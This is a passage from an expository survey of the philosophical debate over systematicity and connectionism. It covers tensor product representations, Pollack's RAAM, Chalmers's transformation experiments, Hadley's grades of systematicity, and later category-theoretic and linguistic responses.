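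Compressing nine products into three numbers loses information, so recovery is only approximate. Plate therefore added a clean-up memory, which stores the vector of every known item and returns the one that best matches the noisy answer. If Mary is (2, 1, 0), the noisy answer (4, 5, 3) has a dot product of 14 with John and 13 with Mary, so the memory returns John by a narrow margin. Plate's vectors had hundreds or thousands of randomly chosen numbers, positive and negative, so that the unwanted parts mostly cancelled out.

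A fixed-length sentence code can serve as a filler in another sentence code of the same length. This nesting can continue to any depth, but each level adds noise. The number of bindings that one vector can hold reliably grows roughly in proportion to its length. Plate's network therefore loses accuracy with deeper nesting instead of running out of units. This may make it a better model of people, who also get lost in deeply nested sentences, but such a loose resemblance is weak evidence.

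Researchers later developed similar schemes, which Ross Gayler named vector symbolic architectures in 2003. Pentti Kanerva's version uses long strings of zeros and ones, and binds two strings by writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree. Binding 1011 to the role 0110 gives 1101, and applying the same role again gives back 1011. The method is reliable because the strings are long. Two random strings of 10,000 digits agree in about 5,000 places and almost never in as many as 5,500, so a designer can pick role vectors at random and be practically sure that they will not interfere much. Gayler's version multiplies vectors number by number and shuffles the numbers within a vector to mark position. Chris Eliasmith and colleagues used circular convolution in Spaun, a 2012 model with 2.5 million simulated neurons that could recall lists of digits and complete simple patterns.

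All these schemes rely on a clean-up memory or something similar, which replaces a noisy vector that only resembles the one for John with a stored vector that is the same every time. This provides the sameness that Fodor and Pylyshyn had said inferences need. But the memory is a list of discrete items, so these architectures hardly do away with symbols altogether.

### Present, or only recoverable

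Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied directly to Smolensky in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990). They argued that using distributed representations had not freed him, as he had hoped, from the 1988 dilemma of either leaving systematicity unexplained or implementing a language of thought.

Their main objection depends on how they define a constituent. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, quotes their stipulation that one expression is a Classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token a representation is to produce an instance of it. Nobody can write "John loves Mary", for example, without also writing "John". By this test, they argued, the components of a tensor product are not constituents, because the network can hold the code for the sentence without holding the code for John.

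Whether this is true depends on the role vectors. With agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1), the tensor product just puts the two words side by side. The first column of the matrix for "John loves Mary" is the vector for John, (1, 2), and the second is the vector for Mary, (2, 1). Each word has its own pair of units, so this code does have Classical constituents. If the roles are distributed too, with agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1), the matrix has rows (3, −1) and (3, 1). Its first column, (3, 3), is John plus Mary, and its second, (−1, 1), is John minus Mary. The vector for John is now nowhere among the four activities, although unbinding still recovers it exactly, since multiplying the matrix by the agent vector and halving the result gives (1, 2).

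The same example shows why Fodor and Pylyshyn's original equation, F(P and Q) = R( F(P), F(Q) ), does not settle the matter. A tensor code satisfies the equation if R can be any mathematical operation. But Fodor and Pylyshyn meant R to be a physical relation between two brain states, which requires both states to be present.

Fodor and McLaughlin cared about this because, in a Classical machine, the symbol for John is part of the state and helps cause what happens next. If the network contains no token of John, they argued, John's vector can't cause anything, and the network's processes can't be sensitive to constituents. They accused Smolensky of confusing a representation that has constituent structure with one that merely represents it, as the phrase "a sentence with three parts" might.

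Aydede points out that this last step is an empirical claim, and that they do little more to support it than ask how else a process could respond to structure. The code with distributed roles suggests an answer. Suppose a network has to turn any "x loves y" into "y loves x". For fillers x and y, the code has the columns x + y and x − y. Reversing the sign of the second column gives x + y and y − x, which is the code for "y loves x". For John and Mary, the rows (3, −1) and (3, 1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1). One fixed set of weights does this for every pair of fillers, including pairs the network was not trained on, and the network does not recover John or Mary at any stage.

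Smolensky has proved the much more general result that a network can compute, in one step and with a single table of weights, any function built by combining a few basic operations on trees. These operations take out a branch, join two trees, or replace some symbols with others. One of his examples turns the structure of a passive sentence, "Few world leaders are admired by George Bush", into a representation of who admires whom. He says that such "symbolic functions are computed, but not by symbolic computation", because no sequence of operations on symbols describes what happens inside the network.

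This also counts against Lormand's suggestion that codes without symbolic parts are like abbreviations, which a system must expand into proper expressions before it can reason with them. The operations covered by Smolensky's proof need no such expansion, but the proof covers only operations that treat each binding separately. To infer Q from "P" and "if P then Q", a system has to check that the two Ps match, and no operation of this kind can make its result depend on whether they do. Networks can carry out other operations, but Lormand may still be right that some of those require expansion.

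A further objection was that a vector has no unique set of components. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is the sum of John as agent and Mary as patient, given the original roles, but it is also the sum of (3, 3) bound to (½, ½) and (−1, 1) bound to (½, −½). Guarini replies that expressions have the same problem, since one could cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". The division into words is the right one because the machine is built to use it. The same reply can be made for a tensor network, provided that the network's own weights unbind with one particular set of role vectors, but the objection stands if the roles are specified only in the theorist's notes.

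### Explaining without causing

Smolensky agreed that the constituents do not cause what happens next. On his account, the activities of individual units do, and those activities have no conceptual meaning of their own. John and Mary belong to a higher level of description. In an earlier paper on grammar, he had described the same mental representations as distributed patterns at the lower level and symbolic structures at the higher one. The symbols explain what the network can do, but the network does not work by operating on them.

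Smolensky's vectors encode Classical trees, and the structure of the trees is supposed to explain compositionality "acausally", without the trees having any effects. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, thought this sounded "suspiciously like the offer of a free lunch" and concluded that the proposal had no substance.

But something can explain a fact without causing it. It is impossible to lay out 23 coins in several equal rows of more than one coin because 23 is prime, even though being prime exerts no force on the coins. In the same way, the proof about x + y and x − y explains why one set of weights reverses every sentence. The proof mentions x and y, and it would be much harder to see why the method works from a list of activities alone. Smolensky has the stronger argument on this point.

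But the proof assumes that the activity is a sum of fillers multiplied by roles, and something has to make that true. In the network that Guarini describes, the filler units hold the vector for John while the binding units are forming the product. A token of John is therefore among the causes of the sentence code, even though it is not part of the code afterwards. The network depends on machinery that builds the codes by handling one filler and one role at a time, rather as a Classical system would. Who fills the agent role also makes a causal difference, because if Bill had been the agent, the units would have had different activities and the network would have behaved differently. Fodor and McLaughlin are right that a code with distributed roles has no separate part that is John, but it does not follow that the network's processes are insensitive to the sentence's structure.

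The exchange went on for years without agreement. One of Smolensky's replies was sixty-seven pages long, and McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, offered only a partial answer for lack of space. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini reports in the blog post *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind* that Smolensky later said he was surprised to have become "the enemy", because unlike most connectionists he had tried to keep symbolic structures. Most connectionists ignored his proposal too. He thought this was because he had never shown, with a working model and experimental data, that it did better than ordinary networks.

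### Nothing forces a network to bind this way

Fodor and McLaughlin had another objection, which doesn't depend on what counts as a constituent. They accepted that Smolensky could wire up a network so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa. But they said he could just as well wire one that can represent aRb if and only if it can represent zSq, or even *The Last of the Mohicans*. In their view, the Classical picture rules out a mind that can think aRb but not bRa, whereas connectionism neither rules out nor requires such a mind.

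Guarini answers that "connectionist architecture" is too vague to judge, since people apply the name to almost anything that is massively parallel and not Classical, and that the tensor product architecture should be judged instead. A network that has vectors for a, R and b and for the three roles, and that represents relations by multiplying and adding these vectors, can represent bRa as well as aRb, because the multiplication works the same way for any vectors. It could lose only bRa if someone interfered with the multiplication itself.

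This seems a good defence of the design. A mind that used tensor products for all its thoughts would be no more likely to have gaps than one that used sentences, and in that respect Smolensky did what Fodor and Pylyshyn had said only a Classical architecture could do. It does not defend connectionism as a whole, because a network with ordinary units and weights need not use tensor products. Smolensky chose the multiplication because he wanted structured representations, and he fixed the role vectors in advance. Some networks have since learned their own codes for sentences, and researchers have found approximate tensor products in a few of them, but the 1988 theory gave no reason to expect this. Fodor and McLaughlin were therefore right that tensor products do not follow from connectionist principles. How much that matters depends on whether a theory of the mind has to guarantee systematicity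 or only show how it is possible, and on whether the Classical theory can itself guarantee it.

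## Structure without parts: learned codes for whole sentences

Smolensky fixed his role vectors in advance and chose how the network would combine them with fillers. The computer scientist Jordan Pollack left both to training. His 1988 network learns to compress a whole sentence into a vector no longer than the vector for a single word, and to expand that vector back into the sentence. No particular units in the vector stand for John, so it is not a Classical expression. Connectionists wanted to know whether it could still serve the same functions as one.

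### Two ways to build a whole from parts

In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), the philosopher Tim van Gelder pointed out that a representation can be built from parts in two senses. He developed the idea in a longer article the following year.

Concatenative compositionality keeps the parts inside the whole, as Fodor and McLaughlin's definition of a Classical constituent requires. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole, so the whole need not contain them.

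Van Gelder's example uses Kurt Gödel's method of turning logical formulas into numbers. Suppose the number for "not" is 3 and the number for P is 5. The number for "not P" is then

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944.

To decode 1944, we divide by 2 as many times as we can, which is three, and then divide the result by 3 as many times as we can, which is five. These counts give back 3 and 5 in the right order. But the written numeral "1944" contains neither a 3 nor a 5, since, as van Gelder remarks of the 5, every written 5 has a flat top and nothing in "1944" does.

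Tensor products are concatenative if the role vectors give each word its own units, and only functionally compositional if the roles are distributed.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that similarly structured representations play similar roles in thought, and they assumed that a representation without Classical constituents has no structure for a process to respond to. Van Gelder replied that they had overlooked a class of codes, including those in Pollack's network, whose structure is the way activity is spread over the units. Codes built in similar ways tend to lie close together, and a process could respond to this structure. Van Gelder admitted that connectionists had hardly begun to build such processes. He thought the best argument for the Classical view might be that nobody would ever build one for anything as complex as human thought.

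### Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory

Pollack's *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* describes a network called a recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM. "Auto-associative" means that the network learns to reproduce its own input. A compressor turns two vectors into one vector of the same length as each, and a reconstructor is trained to turn that vector back into the original two.

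Suppose each word has a vector of ten numbers, and "John loves Mary" is a tree with "John" on the left and "loves Mary" on the right. Training then goes as follows:

1. The compressor receives the vectors for "loves" and "Mary", twenty numbers in all, and produces ten. Call this vector R.
2. The reconstructor receives R and tries to produce the original twenty numbers.
3. Backpropagation adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the error.
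4. The compressor receives the vectors for "John" and R, and produces a new vector, S. The reconstructor tries to restore "John" and R from it, and the weights change again.

S is the code for the whole sentence. To decode it, the reconstructor splits S into "John" and R, and then splits R into "loves" and "Mary". The network also needs a test for recognising a word, so that it stops splitting when it reaches one.

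This is difficult for two reasons. First, R is both an output of the compressor and part of the training data, so the data keep changing while the network learns. Second, training checks only one decoding step at a time. The reconstructor never restores R perfectly, so the method relies on the copy being close enough for the next step to work.

In principle, two vectors can fit into the space of one without losing anything. Pollack shows how with a function that interleaves the binary digits of two numbers, and decimal digits also work. Let John be 0.1, loves 0.2 and Mary 0.3. Interleaving "loves" and "Mary" gives 0.23. Interleaving John, written as 0.10, with 0.23 gives 0.1203. "Mary loves John" becomes 0.3201. Taking every other digit reverses each step. A single unit could hold the whole sentence as its level of activity, and a unit with an activity of 0.1203 has no part with an activity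 of 0.1. But the number of digits doubles with each level of nesting, so a unit with limited precision soon can't store them all.

Real RAAMs can also represent only a limited number of trees. Pollack first trained one with ten-number codes on seven trees made of parts of speech, such as a determiner followed by a noun. It could then represent only 32 new trees. A larger network with sixteen-number codes could represent many more trees than it was trained on, but still a limited number. Pollack didn't label the small network's training trees as sentences or noun phrases, but one of the ten numbers in its codes seemed to separate the sentences from everything else.

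He also tested a simple inference on the larger network's codes. He trained a separate network to turn the code for "X loved Y" into the code for "Y loved X", where X and Y could each be John, Mary, Pat or the man. After training on 12 of the 16 possible cases, the network got the other four right, although it had no built-in procedure for finding X and Y and swapping them. But four test cases are very few, and in four of the 16 possible cases the same person fills both roles, so there is nothing to swap.

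### From active to passive in one step

*Connectionism and compositionality*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1993), describes a larger experiment of this kind. He used active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". Five possible words for each of the subject, verb and object gave 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sentences of each type.

Chalmers's RAAM compressed three vectors at a time, rather than two, into one. Every vector had 13 numbers. An active sentence took one compression, with the subject, verb and object as the three inputs. A passive sentence such as "Michael is loved by John" took three. The network first compressed "is loved" and "by John" separately, each padded with a symbol for an empty place, and then combined the results with "Michael". After training on all 250 sentences, the network could encode and decode every one.

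Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 input units, 13 hidden units and 13 output units, to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive counterpart. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the remaining 50 active sentences. The RAAM decoded all 50 outputs into the correct passive sentences. Training in the other direction, from passive to active, worked equally well.

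The new sentences matter because a network trained on all 125 pairs might have memorised them, whereas memorising 75 pairs would not help with the other 50. Chalmers wanted to show that a network of this kind can exist. He did not offer the experiment as a model of how people learn, since nobody has to hear more than half of all possible sentences before learning to form the passive.

A Classical machine would form the passive by finding the subject, verb and object and copying each to a new place. Chalmers's second network converts one sentence code into another in a single pass, without producing a decodable vector for "John" or "Michael", and still gets the structure right. Chalmers therefore regards it as sensitive to structure without being Classical, and as a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that only explicit constituents can affect what a system does.

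It also weakens Lormand's comparison between such codes and abbreviations. He thinks a code without parts may look nothing like the code for a closely related thought. But Pollack's codes reflected the type of phrase they stood for, and Chalmers's network used its codes without expanding them. Forming a passive is much simpler than planning breakfast, Lormand's example, so he could still be right about most reasoning.

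The experiment has two weaknesses. The 50 test sentences were new to the second network but not to the RAAM, which had already learned a readable code for each. According to a follow-up paper, *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, Chalmers found that a RAAM trained on only a sample of the sentences was much worse at encoding the rest. The follow-up attributes this to his choice of codes for the individual words, and reports perfect generalisation on his sentences with different word codes. So this weakness may come from a detail of the experiment.

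The other weakness is that Chalmers calls the step from active to passive "holistic", but perfect scores don't show what the 13 units in the middle of the second network are doing. They might separate the subject from the object in a different code. The network would still lack Classical constituents in Fodor and Pylyshyn's literal sense, but it would come closer to taking the sentence apart than "holistic" implies.

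### The "simplest refutation"

Chalmers also thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument failed on logical grounds, whatever any experiment showed. Chalmers (1990), in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, sets out what he calls the simplest refutation:

1. Nothing in the 1988 argument exempts any kind of network, not even one that implements a Classical system.
2. So if the argument works, it shows that no network can have a compositional semantics.
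3. But a network that implements a Classical system does have one, as everyone agrees, including Fodor and Pylyshyn.
4. So the argument does not work as it stands.

He compares Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who claims to prove that life could not have arisen on any planet. When someone mentions the Earth, she replies that she already knew about it, so she must have proved that life could not have arisen anywhere else. But her proof made no exception for the Earth, so life on Earth shows that the proof is flawed. Any correction that allows for life on Earth may also allow for life on other planets.

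Chalmers thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument goes wrong when it moves from single units to distributed representations. They point out that a concept spread over many neurons can still lack constituents. He agrees, but says they needed to show that it must lack them. If each concept has its own unit, the network can't represent who loves whom, nor can it if it just adds up word vectors. A Turing machine avoids this problem because it can write a symbol on any square of its tape, and so does a network that implements the machine. A RAAM also avoids it. It uses the same units for every sentence, but "John" affects their activities differently as subject and as object.

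Fodor and Pylyshyn can fairly reply that their argument was about architecture, not about what networks can do. They accepted that networks can be systematic, and claimed only that connectionist principles do not explain why minds are. A network that implements a Classical system is not a counterexample, because the Classical design explains its systematicity. On this reading, the second step of the refutation fails.

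Chalmers discusses a related reading, in which Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the premise that no system without Classical constituents can have a compositional semantics. This premise would automatically exempt networks that implement a Classical system. He objects that it assumes what they had to prove and would make their long discussion of networks pointless. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the reading about explanation, which fits the 1988 paper better than Chalmers's own reading does.

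Even so, his comparison with the planets causes them trouble, because once they allow that a higher-level design can explain what units and weights leave unexplained, they have to consider every such design, not only the Classical one. Chalmers imagines a supporter who says that implementations escape the argument because their symbols are at a higher level than the single node. He answers that the supporter has "just discovered the power of distributed representation".

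Tensor products are the better candidate for a rival design, because their systematicity follows from the way they combine vectors. A RAAM has only the systematicity its training produced, so it might encode "John loves Mary" accurately but garble "Mary loves John". The case for learned codes therefore depends much more on how well they generalize to new sentences.

### How new is a new sentence?

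In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, the computer scientist Robert Hadley (1992) noticed that connectionists were counting sentences as new without asking how new they were. He distinguished three grades of systematicity, which he refined in a 1994 article. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) still apply these grades to tests of modern networks.

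| Grade | What the learner can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | New sentences in which each word has a position that it also had in training | "Mary loves John", after "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" |
| Quasi | The same, with one sentence inside another | "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", after simple sentences such as "Jane saw Tom" |
| Strong | Words in positions that they never had in training | A sentence with "Tom" as its subject, after training with "Tom" only as an object |

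Under Hadley's 1992 definition, a learner could be strongly systematic without handling embedded sentences. He later required such learners to handle words in new positions inside embedded sentences as well.

Hadley argues that people are strongly systematic from an early age. He imagines a girl at the zoo who hears her mother say "look at the otter" and asks what an otter is. Her mother points to one. Soon afterwards the girl says that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence. Hadley also cites a 1974 study by Katz, Baker and Macnamara, which found that young children understand a new name in sentences within minutes of learning it.

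Networks had passed much easier tests. Mark St. John and James McClelland trained one to work out who did what to whom in active and passive sentences made from ten nouns and ten verbs. They trained it on 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences, and it interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. But each noun appears in each position in a tenth of the sentences, which is 200. The network would have missed seeing a noun in a particular position during training only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test sentences. This is extremely unlikely if St. John and McClelland chose the test sentences at random, as Hadley assumes. He concludes that they had tested only for weak systematicity.

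The same calculation applies to Chalmers's experiment. Each name was the subject of 25 of his 125 active sentences, so it would have been new as a subject in the test only if all 25 were among the 50 test sentences. The odds against this are well over a billion to one. His perfect score therefore shows weak systematicity. This is enough to rule out a look-up table, but it is much less than the girl at the zoo can do.

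Hadley's grades measure what a learner can do after a certain amount of experience, which differs slightly from Fodor and Pylyshyn's concern with which thoughts a mind can have. Vegner and colleagues regard the grades as a way to make Fodor and Pylyshyn's idea testable, but warn that such tests can mislead. Psychologists once used a matching task to test whether animals understand "same" and "different", and some animals were solving it by responding to how varied the items were. Similarly, a network might reach even the strong grade in some unexpected way, and a network with structured representations might fail because another part of it can't use them.

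### A symbol the network had never met

Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, responded to Hadley's challenge. They proposed their own scale of novelty, which runs from none, through new sentences, new positions and entirely new words, to new words at a new depth of nesting. They expected an entirely new word to be harder for a network than a familiar word in a new position, so they set out to test both.

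The task was to apply a rule of logic that turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B", and back. A could be any of the four letters p, q, r and s. B could be one of these letters, or an "if" or "or" formula made from two of them, which gives 4 + 16 + 16 = 36 possibilities. This made 4 × 36 = 144 pairs of formulas, or 288 inferences counting both directions. Of these, 126 did not contain s.

Niklasson and van Gelder trained a network on those 126 inferences and then tested it on the 162 that did contain s. It got every one right in all five runs from different starting weights. To test for Hadley's strong grade, they let s appear in training but never to the left of "if–then" or "or". That left 168 inferences for training, and the network again got all 288 right in each of five runs.

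Unlike Chalmers, they trained the RAAM and the transforming network together, so errors in the logical task also changed how the RAAM encoded the formulas. The codes became suited to the task as well as to decoding, and this seemed to improve generalisation somewhat.

The most questionable step is how s got its vector. Niklasson and van Gelder had trained a separate RAAM to combine each letter with its category, labelling p, q and r as "proposition". To introduce s, they gave this RAAM a new pattern with the same label and, without further training, used the result as the vector for s instead of a random one. In a smaller version of the experiment, which they examined more closely, the vectors for formulas containing s lay between those for familiar formulas. The network could treat s correctly because s resembled the familiar letters.

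Decoding also had help from a set of stored vectors. Niklasson and van Gelder read off an answer by finding the stored vector closest to the network's output, which worked only if s was among the stored vectors. Plate's clean-up memory also finds the closest stored vector.

They defend the label by saying that nobody could use a new word such as "zork" properly without knowing whether it is a noun or a verb. This is reasonable, and the girl at the zoo also knows that an otter is a kind of animal before she talks about it. But she works that out from what she sees and hears, whereas the experimenters supplied the category of s. Phillips's objection to explaining systematicity by similar vectors applies here too.

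Niklasson and van Gelder concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, though they called the model far too crude to describe real human abilities and had not tested it on deeper nesting than in training. In *On being systematically connectionist*, published the same year, they remarked that no major defender of the Classical view had yet conceded in print that any network had succeeded. In a Classical machine, a rule that turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B" works whatever symbols take the place of A and B, but Niklasson and van Gelder did not expect their network to handle a symbol whose vector was completely unlike those used in training.

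## Must a theory of mind guarantee systematicity, or only allow it?

Niklasson and van Gelder's network drew every test inference correctly, but one successful network does not explain why minds in general are systematic. How much connectionists still have to explain depends on what a theory of the mind is supposed to show. There are three possible demands:

- Possibility: minds of this design can be systematic.
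- Default: minds of this design are systematic unless something extra prevents it.
- Guarantee: minds of this design cannot fail to be systematic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted in 1988 that networks can be systematic. But they wanted a theory that rules out punctate minds, which can think one thought without being able to think closely related ones, and this seems to require that the theory guarantee systematicity. Fodor and McLaughlin later held that the Classical picture does rule out such minds. Some recent defenders of the argument claim only that Classical minds are systematic by default.

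### A language with four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a group of minds that all speak a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a list of four unrelated items and behave perfectly. A list is probably the most efficient method for such a small language. But it doesn't explain why every mind in the group has all four sentences.

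Each of the four sentences aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb can be on the list or off it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible lists, and nothing about lists favours the complete one over one that lacks bRa. Suppose instead that a mind builds its sentences from names and the relation R, and that any name can go on either side of R. A mind with both names can build all four sentences. A mind with only the name a can build only aRa, a mind with only b can build only bRb, and a mind with no names can build none. The other twelve sets can't occur, including every set that has aRb without bRa.

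Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that these minds might store a list. But they say that if the list's completeness is important for understanding the minds, we need some level of analysis that explains it. This is hard to defend, because if no mind in the group builds its sentences from names, a grammar describes the pattern without producing it. The grammar could explain the lists' completeness only if something like it helped produce them earlier, for example when the minds learned the language.

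### Grammars with gaps

In a footnote, Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can contrive a symbolic system that blocks some combinations. Their example is a relation among three things, as in "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". If any of the three terms a, b and c can fill any place, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 formulas. A rule might allow only a in the first place and only b or c in the other two, which leaves four. A mind with this rule could think that Ann introduced Bill to Claire but not that Bill introduced Ann to Claire. Its representations would still have constituents, so the mind would be Classical without being fully systematic.

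They reply that the contrived rule is strictly more complex than the ordinary one and would need special motivation. Symbolic systems are therefore systematic by default, though not guaranteed to be.

Gaps in what a grammar can produce don't always make it more complex. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, describe a grammar that puts an agent before "loves" and a patient after it. If it has separate lists of agents and patients, with John and Mary on both, removing John from the list of patients makes the grammar shorter. It can then produce "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Such a gap makes the grammar more complex only if both positions draw on a single list of names.

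English speakers do seem to use a single list of noun phrases for subjects and objects. Pinker presents evidence that children never give noun phrases one structure as subjects and another as objects, which supports this. But the single list is a further fact about people and does not follow from the claim that thoughts have constituents.

### Aizawa's argument against both sides

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa (2003) argues that neither the Classical theory nor connectionism explains systematicity, because both rely on arbitrary added assumptions. He takes his standard for explanation from the history of science. Some planets occasionally seem to move backwards across the night sky. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could fit this fact by adding epicycles, small circles that the planets follow while also going round the Earth, but nothing else in their theory required them. If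 the Earth and the other planets all go round the Sun, the apparent backward motion follows from their changing positions.

Phillips's (2007) review of Kenneth Aizawa's *The Systematicity Arguments* illustrates the problem for connectionism. Suppose that only networks with an even number of nodes were systematic. A connectionist could fit the facts by assuming that every brain has an even number of nodes, but connectionism would give no reason to expect this. A Classical theorist who assumes that every mind has a grammar without gaps is in a similar position.

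Hadley had noticed the same symmetry and concluded that both theories do explain systematicity, since each implies it given suitable assumptions. Aizawa answers that implying a fact is not enough to explain it. McLaughlin tried to avoid the problem by saying that the only Classical grammars are "canonical" ones. Phillips and Wilson (2016) object in *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture* that it is unclear what makes a grammar canonical apart from its support for systematicity.

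In *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, Antony (1991) had already criticised the 1988 argument as an invalid inference to the best explanation, but agreed that it set connectionists an important empirical challenge.

Aizawa's standard may be too strict. Phillips notes that Aizawa relies on historical examples because philosophers cannot say exactly what the right standard is. He adds that the planets may be a poor model for cognitive science. Scientists explain the freezing of water, for example, by water's underlying structure. An added assumption also stops being arbitrary once independent evidence supports it. Epicycles would have been easier to defend if astronomers had known about the moons of Jupiter, which circle a body that is itself moving.

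The way people learn language provides some independent evidence for a single list of names. *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* (Aizawa, 2020) describes a speaker who can use the four sentences about John, Mary and love. After learning "likes" from the single sentence "John likes Mary", the speaker can use eight. Learning the passive brings the number to sixteen. This is easy to understand if the speaker uses the same names with every verb and in every position, and just as easy if the speaker has one vector for each name and one way of binding vectors to roles. The example therefore supports tensor products as much as mental sentences.

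Aizawa also identifies an advantage of the Classical theory over unstructured representations. When the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think another, the two thoughts are related in meaning. This need not have been so, since we can imagine a mind in which the ability to think that John loves Mary depends on the ability to think that the cat is on the mat. The Classical theory explains the relation by the constituents the thoughts share, without a further assumption. Tensor products have this advantage too, because the codes for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are built from the same three word vectors.

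### A guarantee from mathematics

Phillips and Wilson try to supply the missing guarantee with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the maps between them. They rely on universal properties. Roughly, a construction has a universal property if every other candidate is related to it in exactly one way.

For the four propositions about John, Mary and love, one map takes each proposition to the lover, and another takes it to the person loved. Suppose a mind represents the propositions by ordered pairs of names and can read off either name in a pair. There is then exactly one way to assign pairs so that the first name is always the lover and the second is always the person loved. "John loves Mary" must get (John, Mary), and "Mary loves John" must get (Mary, John). A set of codes that always allows exactly one such assignment is called a product.

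There must be at least one assignment, so the codes cannot have gaps. If (Mary, John) were missing, the mind would have no code for "Mary loves John". There must also be at most one, so the mind cannot change its conventions from one proposition to the next. The mind could always put the loved person first, but if it did so only for "Mary loves John", the code would be (John, Mary), and the mind would wrongly conclude that John is the lover.

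This also addresses a weakness in the Classical account that Phillips and Wilson (2011) describe in *Categorial Compositionality II*. A mind might put "loves" before the names, while its inference processes work only if "loves" comes after them. Its thoughts would have constituents and its processes would be sensitive to structure, but the Classical theory has to assume that the processes match the format of the thoughts.

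Phillips and Wilson add a condition called an adjunction, which fixes how the mind forms products from their ingredients. From this they derive that if a mind can represent "John loves Mary" and work out who the lover is, it can do the same for "Mary loves John". They also keep names and relations in separate types, so the theory does not allow the thought "loves loves loves". They argue that these types are not an arbitrary addition, because in category theory every element belongs to some type.

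The derivation guarantees systematicity for any mind that forms its thoughts in this way, but it does not show that human minds do. In their later paper, Phillips and Wilson accept that their explanation assumes a suitable context and describe the origin of that context as a new challenge. A Classical theorist could offer a similar conditional guarantee for any mind with a canonical grammar. The derivation also does not favour symbols over vectors, because products exist for spaces of vectors as well as for sets of symbols.

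Phillips and Wilson infer from the theory that children younger than about five are not systematic, because several reasoning abilities that seem to require products appear at around that age. They say that this claim needs more direct tests. It fits poorly with Hadley's view that children can use a new word in new positions from an early age.

### How systematic are language and thought?

All these explanations assume that there is a clear fact to explain. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, doubts this. On a common definition, a language is systematic if words of the same kind can always replace one another without making a sentence ungrammatical. English often fails this test:

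| Words of the same kind | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| stow, put | John stowed his gear | John put his gear |
| show, describe | Alice showed Martha the book | Alice described Martha the book |
| every, each | almost every apple | almost each apple |
| full, fond | The basket is full | John is fond |

Some of these restrictions have little to do with meaning. According to Johnson, "describe" doesn't fit the pattern in the table, roughly because its stress is not on the first syllable.

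A defender of systematicity could say that "show" and "describe" belong to different kinds, and could divide the kinds further whenever another exception turned up. Johnson replies with the verbs "boil", "eat" and "cook". We can say "the meat boiled" and "the meat cooked", but not "the meat ate". We can say "Mary ate" and "Mary cooked" without mentioning any food, but "Mary boiled" doesn't mean that she boiled something. Linguists can explain this with two overlapping kinds of verb, both of which include "cook". Putting each verb in a kind of its own would hide what "cook" has in common with "boil" and "eat". The defender could instead require only that words belonging to all the same kinds be interchangeable, but this is true of any language by definition.

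These examples count against the systematicity of language more than the systematicity of thought. Readers understand "Alice described Martha the book", and Johnson accepts that an ungrammatical sentence can have a clear meaning. But supporters of the Classical view used language as their main evidence about thought. If language isn't systematic in the required sense, they need other evidence, and Johnson thinks intuition is too unreliable to serve. A language of thought might have odd restrictions of its own, as every natural language does.

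Johnson also discusses a case that doesn't depend on grammar. The philosopher Robert Cummins had claimed that anyone who can see or imagine two objects in a scene can see or imagine them with their places switched. Johnson can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but not the sphere inside the box. This seems to show a limit on imagery rather than on thought, because we have to understand the idea of the sphere inside the box to see that it is impossible.

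Johnson concludes from this dependence on kinds that connectionists face no special problem. Suppose a network accepts "John loves Sue" and even "Shot loves John", but rejects "Sue loves John". We can always find some way of sorting its words that makes its language systematic. Its mistake is then to sort words differently from English speakers, which is an ordinary error of detail. This shows that claims about systematicity need an independent account of the kinds involved. But the original question remains, because we can still ask why no one who understands "John loves Sue" sorts people's names the way this network does.

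Aizawa suggests asking, more modestly, why thought is as systematic as it is. Fodor and Pylyshyn write in the abstract of their 1988 paper that cognitive capacities "always exhibit certain symmetries", but elsewhere in the paper they call it uncertain how systematic natural languages are. Fodor argued in 1987 that even a little systematicity causes trouble for theories that would allow none. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin defends the stronger claim that the ability to think aRb always comes with the ability to think bRa.

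The modest version of the claim, which allows some gaps in systematicity, is easier to defend, and it makes the demand for a guarantee less reasonable. If human thought has such gaps, a theory that rules them out is false. A theory that makes minds systematic by default and explains what can interfere fits better. Phillips and Wilson extended their own theory to partly systematic abilities for a similar reason.

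### Reasoning by content

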